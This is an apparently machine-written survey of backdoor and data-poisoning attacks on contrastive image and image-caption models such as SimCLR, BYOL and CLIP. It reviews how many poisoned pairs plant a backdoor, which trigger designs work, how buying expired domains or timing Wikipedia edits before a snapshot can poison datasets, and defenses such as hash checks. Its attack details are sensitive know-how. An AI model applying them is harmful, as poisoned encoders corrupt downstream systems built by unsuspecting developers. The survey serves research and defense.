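# Backdoor and Poisoning Attacks on Contrastive Pre-training, and the Case for Studying Generative Objectives

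## What is contrastive pre-training, and where can an attacker interfere with it?

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabeled data. The model solves a task built from the data itself, such as recognizing that two crops came from the same photograph, and what it learns is useful for other tasks. Developers usually run this training, called pre-training, once at large scale and reuse the result in many later systems. Contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples with one another, dominated self-supervised work on images around 2020. Since 2021, security researchers have shown that an attacker who tampers with a little of the training data, or with the finished model, can plant hidden behavior that surfaces in systems the attacker never touched. Most of the early experiments on images studied contrastive learning, and far fewer studied generative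 objectives, which train the model to predict or rebuild missing parts of the data.

Suppose a company collects hundreds of millions of images from the web and trains an encoder on them. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to similar inputs. ResNet-50, a commonly used network, produces 2,048 numbers per image. A second company wants software that recognizes traffic signs but has only a few thousand labeled photographs of them, too few to train a large network from scratch. It downloads the encoder, runs each photograph through it, and trains a small classifier, called the downstream classifier, on the resulting embeddings. These embeddings are the classifier's only input, so it inherits any flaws in them.

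In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built a small version of this arrangement. They pre-trained an encoder on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles, and reused it to build a classifier for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 categories. Before any tampering, the classifier correctly identified 81.84% of test images, although CIFAR10 has no class for traffic signs.

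### Learning by comparison

The best-known recipe for contrastive learning on images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. It takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each one: copies with a random crop, distorted colors and some blur. The encoder turns every view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that embedding to a shorter vector z. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For any given view, the 2(N − 1) views that come from other images serve as negatives. The loss for a positive pair (i, j), which is the quantity that training tries to lower, is

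$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The denominator sums over every other view in the batch, including the partner.

The smallest workable batch has two images, so each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the negatives have similarities of 0.1 and 0 to a given view. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the numerator is exp(1.8), about 6.05. The denominator is that plus exp(0.2) and exp(0), about 1.22 and 1, for a total of 8.27. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the partner's similarity is only 0.2, the numerator drops to 1.49, the fraction drops to 0.40, and the loss rises to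 about 0.91. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to move from the second case toward the first. The loss also rises when a negative is more similar to the view. With the partner still at 0.9, raising one negative from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the loss from 0.31 to about 0.69.

In practice the batches are much bigger. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images per batch, which gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. After training they discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. Their best encoder, frozen and combined with a linear classifier, reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

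A network can lower the contrastive loss by encoding any feature that two views share and other images lack, whether or not that feature relates to what the image shows. Chen and colleagues found a harmless example. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colors, and they conjectured that a network can match views by color alone without learning anything about objects, which is why SimCLR distorts the colors. A small pattern that an attacker has pasted onto some of the images is another feature that two views can share.

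*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) applied contrastive training to images and their captions. Its model, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space. A batch of N image-caption pairs allows N × N pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the rest. The loss is averaged over two tasks, finding the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involved about a billion wrong pairings. The 400 million training pairs came from public sources on the internet. A model like this can classify images with no downstream training, which is called zero-shot classification. To look for stop signs, a developer embeds the sentence "a photo of a stop sign" and a sentence for each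 alternative, then picks the one closest to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues first tried a generative objective, predicting the words of the caption, but gave it up because it was slow. Switching from a simplified form of word prediction to the contrastive task made learning about four times as efficient.

Some closely related methods have no negatives. In BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020), an "online" network processes one view of an image and predicts the output that a second, "target" network gives for another view. The loss is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity of prediction and target, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2 regardless of the other images. A network that gave every image the same embedding would have zero loss and be useless, but Grill and colleagues did not observe this collapse. They hypothesize that two design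 choices prevent it. Only the online network has the extra component that makes the prediction, and the target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights instead of being trained on the loss. BYOL still pulls together two views of one image, which is the part of training that matters most to an attacker.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the missing label

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input in advance, such as a photograph of a particular stop sign, and tries to make the model misclassify it. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a small colored square. The attacker chooses a target class and wants the model to assign any input with the trigger to it, including images that didn't exist when the attack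 began.

Work on backdoors began with ordinary supervised training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, labeled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained only on clean images, so a buyer who tested it on held-out images would have noticed little. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, and the rate was a few points higher when the trigger was a picture of a bomb or a flower. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

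They also tested reusing a backdoored network. They kept its lower layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the upper ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, dropped far less, from 72.7% on clean signs to 70.2% on signs with the trigger. Part of the backdoor had survived, since the trigger caused more mistakes, but it did not send signs to a class the attacker had picked.

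Gu and colleagues could put the wrong label on a triggered picture, but self-supervised pre-training has no labels to falsify, and the relevant classes may not exist until a later developer defines them. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, explain that the most an attacker can do is try to control an image's embedding and hope that the later classifier gets it wrong in the intended way. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would try to make the encoder place every picture with a yellow square close to the embeddings of speed-limit signs. The second firm then trains its classifier on its own clean photographs, and the classifier learns which region of the embedding space counts as "speed limit". The attack works if the triggered pictures fall inside that region, which the attacker cannot check beforehand. In one failed case, Jia and colleagues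 tied a backdoor to a photograph of a truck that the downstream classifier misclassified, and the classifier put only 0.23% of triggered images in the truck class.

Captions give the attacker something closer to a label, since a false caption can name the target class. But training can reconcile a mismatched image and caption by moving the embedding of either one, and the attack corrupts the image encoder only if the image's embedding moves.

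### Three points of attack

Shen, He and colleagues (2022) sort backdoor attacks by the stage at which the attacker interferes in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*. They test a generative method, which hides patches of an image and predicts them from the rest, but they note that the scheme applies to self-supervised models in general.

| Point of attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | What stays out of reach |
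|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | A small share of the images or image-caption pairs | What pictures or captions of the target class look like | The model's settings and everything downstream |
| Released model | The encoder's weights | Which task and class to aim at, with at least one example image of that class | The downstream data and training |
| Downstream training data | A small number of labeled examples | The downstream task | The encoder and its pre-training data |

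An attacker can poison the pre-training data without access to anyone's computers, by putting altered images on public web pages and waiting for a data-collection script to download them. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that inspecting such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labeling it, and self-supervised learning is meant to avoid that cost. If the collection has no captions, the attacker's main choice is which pictures receive the trigger. Attackers usually choose pictures of the target class, such as speed-limit signs, so that the model learns to treat the trigger as part of what those signs look like.

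This attacker is limited by how much data they can poison. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered. Earlier researchers attacking supervised models commonly assumed a rate of about 1%, which for CLIP would mean 4 million image-caption pairs. Carlini and Terzis thought this unrealistic and considered attackers who could poison 100 to 10,000 times fewer.

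An attacker who alters a released model has more control over the encoder than one who poisons its training data. Jia and colleagues describe two such attackers: a dishonest provider who trains the encoder, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, modifies it and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. The attacker needs an example image of the target class and a pool of unlabeled images, which need not come from the original pre-training data. The attack has less reach than data poisoning because it harms only customers who take their encoder from an untrusted source, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

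The downstream stage uses labeled data again, so an attacker can poison it much as Gu and colleagues did in 2017. Shen and colleagues rank this as the easiest of the three attacks to carry out and poisoning the pre-training data as the hardest. But poisoned downstream data does less damage because it affects only one classifier, while a backdoor in a popular encoder can reach many classifiers, even if their builders made no mistakes.

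Other papers classify the points of attack differently. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses three stages: pre-training, fine-tuning (adjusting a pre-trained model to a particular task) and inference (using the model). This leaves no separate stage for tampering between training and download. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) adds federated learning, in which many parties train one encoder together without pooling their data. A malicious participant can poison its own images and also send doctored updates to the shared weights.

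### Measuring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of the downstream task's test images that the classifier assigns to the target class after the tester pastes the trigger onto them. The baseline is the rate on the same triggered images for a classifier built on a clean encoder.

The baseline is seldom zero, because some test images may already belong to the target class and a clean classifier puts some others there by mistake. In a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier on a clean encoder would put 10% of the images in the target class, and Jia and colleagues measured 10.38% on such a set. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, their baseline was 2.79%, against 98.64% after the attack. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the baseline was 37.53%, because the target class was the digit one, the most common digit in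 the set. A 40% success rate would therefore indicate a serious attack on GTSRB but almost no effect on SVHN. The baseline matters most when judging whether an attack has failed. Shen and colleagues took an attack that had worked against contrastive learning and tried it on masked image modeling, where its success rate on CIFAR10 was only 2.83 percentage points above the baseline.

A backdoor also has to stay hidden, so researchers report accuracy on clean images for both the clean and the backdoored model. If clean accuracy falls sharply, the victim has a reason to throw the model away.

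Not every paper uses the success rate, which makes results hard to compare. Saha and colleagues count false positives, meaning triggered images from other classes that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target class. This count excludes genuine members of the target class, but it depends on the number of test images. For backdoors, Carlini and Terzis mostly use their own measure, the backdoor z-score. It is the average similarity between the embeddings of two triggered images minus the average for two clean images, divided by the standard deviation for clean pairs. In one of their models, clean pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.1 and triggered pairs 0.78, a difference of five standard deviations. They adopted the z-score because success rates varied too much between training runs, and training enough models to average out the noise would have taken too much compute. The z-score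 measures how tightly triggered images cluster, but not whether the cluster lies in the target class, so a high z-score is weaker evidence of a successful attack than a high success rate. The two measures are easy to confuse. Kuniyilh and Machacy list the attack with a success rate above 90%, although Carlini and Terzis report their backdoor results mainly as z-scores.

### The first attacks, 2021

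Three groups started the field within about three months, and each described its work as a first. Saha and colleagues released their paper in May 2021 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning before. Their attacker poisons a set of images without labels or captions. They mainly attacked BYOL and MoCo v2, the latter a contrastive method broadly similar to SimCLR.

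In June, Carlini and Terzis followed with an attack on a CLIP-type model using poisoned image-caption pairs. They initially claimed to be the first to attack contrastive learning methods in general. That was too broad, because the May paper, which they cited, had already attacked MoCo v2, a contrastive method. In the final version, they limit the claim to multimodal contrastive learning, which uses more than one kind of data, and this is consistent with the earlier work.

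In August Jia and colleagues presented *BadEncoder* as "the first backdoor attack to self-supervised learning". They named Carlini and Terzis as concurrent and did not mention Saha and colleagues. Their attack was distinctive because it modifies an already trained encoder, and does so without a labeled dataset. They discuss several forerunners outside self-supervised learning, including a "latent backdoor" that passes from a pre-trained classifier to classifiers derived from it, but which needs a large labeled dataset. They also cite an attack by Zhang and colleagues on pre-trained language models, and distinguish it from theirs partly because they work with images. Those language models had learned by predicting text, which is self-supervised learning with a generative objective, so the claim to be first holds at most for image encoders.

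## How many poisoned image-caption pairs does it take to backdoor a model like CLIP?

Carlini and Terzis put 300 poisoned pairs into a training set of 3 million, or one pair in ten thousand, and the resulting CLIP-type model had a backdoor that worked about half the time. With only three poisoned pairs, they succeeded 40% of the time in making a model misclassify a single photograph chosen in advance. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. Backdooring a model of that size would take 40,000 poisoned pairs if an attacker needs the same share of the data, but only 300 if the same number is enough.

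### Why the captions vary

For targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a photograph, say of a dog, and a wrong label, say "basketball". Each poisoned pair combines that photograph with a different caption that mentions basketball. Carlini and Terzis found captions by searching the training data for the label word. Some were misleading, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most were suitable and the attack still worked. They also tried the 80 sentence templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". Using these templates assumes the attacker knows how people will query the model.

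The attack works only if training moves the photograph's embedding and not the caption's. If the attacker used a single caption, training could move that caption's embedding toward pictures of dogs. With twenty captions, training would have to move twenty embeddings, and because the captions share words with those of real basketball pictures, training on the real pairs would counteract the change. Carlini and Terzis use a varied set of captions because they argue that it is simpler for the model to learn to move the one photograph, which satisfies all twenty. An attacker willing to corrupt either encoder would not have this problem, but they wanted to corrupt the image encoder.

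For a backdoor, each poisoned pair also uses a different photograph, with the same trigger pasted on it and a caption that mentions the target class. The trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard on a 224 × 224 image, about 0.5% of the area. It is the only visual feature that the poisoned photographs reliably share, so it best predicts their captions. In these experiments the captions came only from the training data, and the attacker did not need to know the templates.

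### Three pairs for one photograph, 300 for a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis used two collections of captioned images from the web, Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. They trained an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 30 passes over the data. Training one model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on YFCC. They trained 32 models to measure how often an attack succeeded. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

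For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis chose a random photograph and a random wrong class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, then inserted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. With three pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels, needed 0.1%, a thousand times more. They attribute the difference to memorization. Neural networks fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and the gap is wider for contrastive models than for supervised ones. The attacker's photograph is itself a training example, so the model only has to memorize it.

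A backdoor is harder to plant than poison for a chosen photograph, because the model must respond to the trigger on pictures it has never seen. It also takes more compute to study. One model can contain poison for several chosen photographs at once, but Carlini and Terzis could plant only one backdoor per model, so they had to train 32 models for each poisoning rate. Testing three rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. At a rate of 0.01%, the 300 pairs mentioned above, the attack on zero-shot classification succeeded about 50% of the time.

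Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the experiment and got 100% success at the same poisoning rate of 0.01%. Many CC3M links no longer worked, leaving them 2.3 million pairs, of which about 230 were poisoned. Two differences in setup probably favored their attack. They always targeted "banana", partly because it appears often in CC3M, while the 2021 experiments drew classes at random. They also wrote the poisoned captions from the same CLIP templates that the zero-shot test uses. Limited computing resources restricted them to one training run per attack, compared with 32 in the original.

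The figure of 0.01% also depends on the type of encoder and trigger. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of image encoder, Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and reached a 99.8% success rate with the patch. At the same poisoning rate, subtler triggers, such as a photo filter or a faint overlay, succeeded 67% to 98% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 12% to 96% on the transformer. In a stealthier version, they added the patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. Poisoning 0.07% of the data this way succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 but 19% on the transformer.

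An attack that succeeds against zero-shot classification does not always succeed against a downstream classifier. Carlini and Terzis tested both. Their downstream classifier was a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder with 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures. In targeted poisoning, the probe misclassified the targeted photograph if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier was sometimes vulnerable when the probe was not, and they left the reason to future work.

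Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, measured how wide this gap can be. They took the original, fully trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder and trained it further on 500,000 pairs of which 1,500 were poisoned. They compared their own attack with a dozen others, including a plain patch, an adaptation of *BadEncoder* and their earlier attack, BadCLIP. These are the success rates on ImageNet:

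| Attack | Zero-shot classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% |

A plausible reason is that caption poisoning ties the trigger to sentences about the target class. A zero-shot classifier compares pictures with such sentences, whereas a linear probe learns where clean photographs of bananas lie in the embedding space. Triggered pictures may lie close to the sentences but not to the photographs. The two attacks that still work under a linear probe fit this explanation, since both also pull triggered pictures toward the embeddings of real target-class examples. The plain patch did better on another task, CIFAR10, where a linear probe classified 23% of triggered pictures as the target class, against 48% for BadCLIP++. So a developer who trains a classifier on a poisoned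 CLIP encoder has some protection against the simplest backdoors, but how much depends on the task.

### What the z-score measures

To study patch sizes, dataset sizes and model sizes, Carlini and Terzis trained only eight models per setting and used their backdoor z-score in place of the success rate. For an image encoder f, a trigger bd and images u and v from a dataset, they print the definition as

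$$z = \frac{\mathrm{Mean}\left[\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd)\rangle\right] - \mathrm{Mean}\left[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\right]}{\mathrm{Var}\left[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\right]}$$

Here u ⊕ bd is the image u with the trigger pasted on, and the angle brackets stand for the similarity of two embeddings.

The paper's printed z-score formula divides by the variance, which is evidently a slip. A z-score normally divides by the standard deviation, and the paper's text reports its results in standard deviations. The reported figures also fit the standard deviation. Triggered pairs have a similarity of 0.78 and clean pairs about 0.1, a gap of 0.68. If that gap equals five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance, its square, is about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, whereas the paper reports scores between 5.1 and 5.9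 for its full-size models.

To justify the z-score, Carlini and Terzis show that the probability of two ImageNet pictures belonging to the same class grows exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. They conclude that the score directly measures attack success. But in their own results at 300 poisoned pairs, the zero-shot attack still failed about half the time, even though triggered images clustered five standard deviations more tightly than ordinary ones. The success rate may therefore change from one setting to the next even when the z-score does not.

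The less compute-intensive measure let them vary the trigger. A 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, and a 4 × 4 patch began to work. A 16 × 16 patch was significantly better, but larger patches brought no clear gain. Unexpectedly, the better placement depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch fixed in one corner gave a z-score of 2.5 and a randomly placed one gave almost zero, presumably because a moving pattern is harder to learn. Above 300 pairs, random placement produced a much stronger backdoor than fixed placement, and it worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image.

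### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Carlini and Terzis tested how the attack scales by shrinking the training set, because a larger one would have cost too much. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score hardly changed as they varied the total from 50,000 to 3 million examples, which lowered the poisoning rate from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it held steady up to about a million examples, then dropped at 2 and 3 million. They infer that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

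This is less strange given that 30 passes over the data use the 300 poisoned pairs 9,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset. More clean data only spreads them out. With batches of 1,024 pairs, a dataset of 50,000 gives about six poisoned pairs per batch, while a dataset of 3 million gives about one in every ten batches. The z-scores suggest that the model learned the trigger about equally well either way.

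The threshold may rise with dataset size, however. Seventy-five pairs were enough in a dataset of 1 million but not in one of 3 million, and no experiment shows at what size 300 pairs would stop being enough. The original CLIP's training set was more than 130 times as large as the largest dataset in this test. The test also relied on the z-score, which has the weakness described above.

The YFCC results are actual success rates, but they are harder to interpret. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million misled the model about a chosen photograph 20% of the time, compared with 40% for three pairs among 3 million. Carlini and Terzis take this as a sign that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But if only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, fifteen should have done better than three, not worse. With 32 models, the two rates correspond to about 6 and 13 successes, so chance could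 account for much of the difference. Researchers have since reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the outcome varied from run to run, with a z-score of 5.4 in one and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, every model had a backdoor. The larger models were also more accurate, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by scaling up to a better model. This trend, too, was measured only on models far smaller than those in commercial use, and they were weak by later standards. Huang and colleagues, who followed the same recipe, got a zero-shot accuracy of 17% on ImageNet, while the CLIP model that Liang and colleagues started from scores nearly 60%.

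### Getting poisoned pictures into a real training set

All of these experiments assume that the attacker's pairs are in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can guarantee this cheaply.

Most very large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, an open dataset about as large as CLIP's, pairs each address with a caption. Its maintainers do not distribute the pictures, because storage is expensive and the pictures raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download each picture from its original site, often years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the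 same address. The buyer cannot change the captions or add entries to the list, but can choose addresses whose captions already mention the target class.

In 2022, 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M and 1.04% of those in CC3M were on expired domains. Not all of these domains were for sale, but Carlini and colleagues estimated from 2023 prices that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. An attacker would need that many if the attack required the same poisoning rate as in the 2021 experiments. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

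The attack reaches only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of several datasets and logged requests to those domains for a year. They returned an error message instead of each picture, so they poisoned nobody's data. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures on that dataset's six domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, people downloaded CC3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Across all the datasets, Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

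They also checked that poisoning works under these conditions, with real captions that the attacker cannot edit and a dataset over 100 times the size of CC3M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they chose one unrelated photograph and, in a private copy of LAION-400M, substituted it for 1,000 pictures whose captions named the class and whose domains were for sale. A CLIP model trained on the result misclassified six of the ten photographs as intended. The same training run included an attack on the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter uses CLIP embeddings to detect unsafe pictures, and the attack made it flag nine out of ten harmless pictures.

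This is the only test here near the original CLIP's scale. Each photograph had 1,000 poisoned pairs, over 300 times as many as the three that sometimes sufficed in CC3M, although the poisoned share of the dataset was only 2.5 times as high. Carlini and colleagues did not report smaller numbers, so the minimum could be anywhere below 1,000, and how it scales with dataset size remains an open question. They tested only photographs chosen in advance, not triggers, so the number needed for a backdoor at this scale is unknown. They also needed classes that appear in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. Rare classes might not supply enough. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ToxicTextCLIP* that in a collection of a million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few suitable captions to support an attack with just 30 poisoned texts.

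Carlini and colleagues propose defending against split-view poisoning by having maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading software then discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, have published such hashes, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of CC3M's original 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many users would rather keep the other 1.8 million, so LAION's maintainers made the check optional. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more pictures, but attackers can craft a picture to fool it. Hashes also don't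 protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers first indexed them.

The same paper describes an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia snapshots. The attacker makes a malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot, which keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Wikipedia could counter this by capturing articles in random order, or by holding back each snapshot until trusted editors have had time to correct it. This attack matters more for language models than for CLIP.

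Published research contains no confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a web-scale dataset to attack a model like CLIP. Carlini and colleagues looked for one by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures from those in the original dataset. In CC3M they found one such domain with more than ten pictures, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, where millions of domains had at least one altered picture, they examined a sample of a few thousand and found nothing malicious. Their search would have missed an attacker who owned a site from the start, or who posted the poisoned pictures before the maintainers compiled the dataset.

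### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

A model can also pick up something like a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues were developing a method to find poisoned images by looking for outliers among the embeddings, and they tried it on CC3M without adding any poison. Many of the highest-ranked images were harmless junk, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about number-shaped candles. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than twice the number of poisoned pairs Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

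Huang and colleagues suspected that models trained on this data had learned the cake as a trigger. To test this, they searched for a pattern that, when pasted onto any picture, would move the picture's embedding close to that of the cake caption. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures. A second pattern, for a public model from the OpenCLIP project, worked on 98.92%.

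A search of this kind might find a strong pattern for any caption, with or without a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the resulting patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of pictures. They conclude that CC3M contains an unintentional backdoor and that the public model has learned it. But the control is weak because the cake search began from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark search began from random noise. A fairer control would start the shark search from a picture of a shark. Pasting something cake-like onto a photograph also makes the cake caption partly true, whereas adding a checkerboard doesn't make a caption about bananas any truer. In addition, the count of 798 comes from CC3M, but the public model was trained on the larger CC12M. The evidence makes an accidental backdoor likely but doesn't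 prove it.

### Attacks on CLIP since 2025

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody yet used classifiers of this type where security was critical. But according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers now typically use CLIP as a frozen component of larger systems, including search tools, models that answer questions about pictures, and safety-critical applications. Their operators often have neither access to the encoder's weights nor clean data to test it with.

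Newer attacks report much higher success rates than the 50% reported in 2021, but many of them assume a stronger attacker. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) separates attackers who can only add data from those who also alter the training process, and places BadCLIP in the second group. BadCLIP's successor belongs there too, since Liang and colleagues allow the attacker full control over the data, the training or both. Their headline result, 99.99% success at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, comes from further training a finished model with extra loss terms that strengthen the backdoor. That rate is 30 times the 0.01% in the earlier experiments, and the 1,500 poisoned pairs are five times as many. We can therefore infer little from this result about how many pairs an outsider would have to plant in a training run from scratch.

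In one experiment, Liang and colleagues prepared poisoned pairs using only the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, removed the extra loss terms, and trained other models on those pairs. The backdoor worked 98.74% of the time in a version of CLIP with a different image encoder, compared with 0.05% for a plain patch. It worked between 77% and 86% of the time in three related models, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which model the victim will train.

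They also tested printed triggers, which have to work despite printing flaws and changes in angle and lighting. Their trigger, which resembles the QR codes people are used to seeing on posters and packaging, succeeded 65.03% of the time when printed. The plain patch dropped from 97% on screen to 17.86% in print, and the original BadCLIP from 98.81% to zero. One defense cut their attack's success rate to 0.37%, though it also severely reduced accuracy. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that success stays above 99.90% under nineteen defenses.

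Yao and colleagues attacked the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis had confirmed that an attacker can corrupt it but did not pursue this. When someone adds the trigger, a word or a sentence, to a search query, the model returns pictures of the attacker's chosen class, whatever the rest of the query describes. That class came first in up to 98.68% of triggered queries, and targeted poisoning through captions succeeded up to 95.83% of the time. Yao and colleagues argue that text makes a more durable trigger because websites routinely crop and compress pictures but leave captions alone. A text trigger would be harder to plant, though, because buying an expired domain gives an attacker control over pictures but not over captions, which are already fixed in the published list. The poisoned text has to be online before the maintainers collect it.

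## Can a collection of images without captions or labels be poisoned?

An attacker who poisons a collection of images without captions or labels controls only the pixels. To link a trigger to speed-limit signs, the attacker must put both in the same picture and rely on training to connect them. Saha and colleagues showed that this works, but in their main experiment the trigger redirected fewer than a third of the test images on average. Papers on later attacks report success rates above 90%, although groups that re-ran some of these attacks got very different results.

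### A colored square on half of one class

The 2022 version of their paper uses ImageNet-100, a random subset of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 training images each. Saha and colleagues chose a target class, such as Rottweiler, and pasted a trigger at a random position on half of its images, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The trigger was a blurry colored square of 50 × 50 pixels, nearly ten times the area of the checkerboard that Carlini and Terzis used on CLIP. They pre-trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the whole collection, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels, or about 13 clean images per class. They ran the experiment for ten pairs of target class and trigger.

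To test the backdoor, they pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 validation images. Of these, 4,950 belong to classes other than the target, and each counts as a false positive if it is classified as the target. The table gives averages over the ten pairs. MSF is a relative of BYOL that also pulls an image's embedding toward those of its nearest neighbors. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that don't compare views.

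| Method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of the 4,950 images | Lowest and highest count, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 96 and 1,480 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 289 and 3,682 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 14 and 2,520 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% | 5 and 88 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% | 13 and 154 |

Poisoning raised the number of false positives more than ninetyfold with BYOL, but seven in ten triggered images still did not end up in the target class, and with MoCo v2 nine in ten did not. The poisoned encoders did as well as the clean ones on images without the trigger (50.1% against 49.9% for MoCo v2), so a developer would not have noticed the attack.

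More labeled data downstream made the attack stronger. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifier on 10% of the labels, the average count rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. A plausible reason is that a better classifier locates the target class more accurately in the embedding space, and the poisoned encoder has placed the triggered images close to that class.

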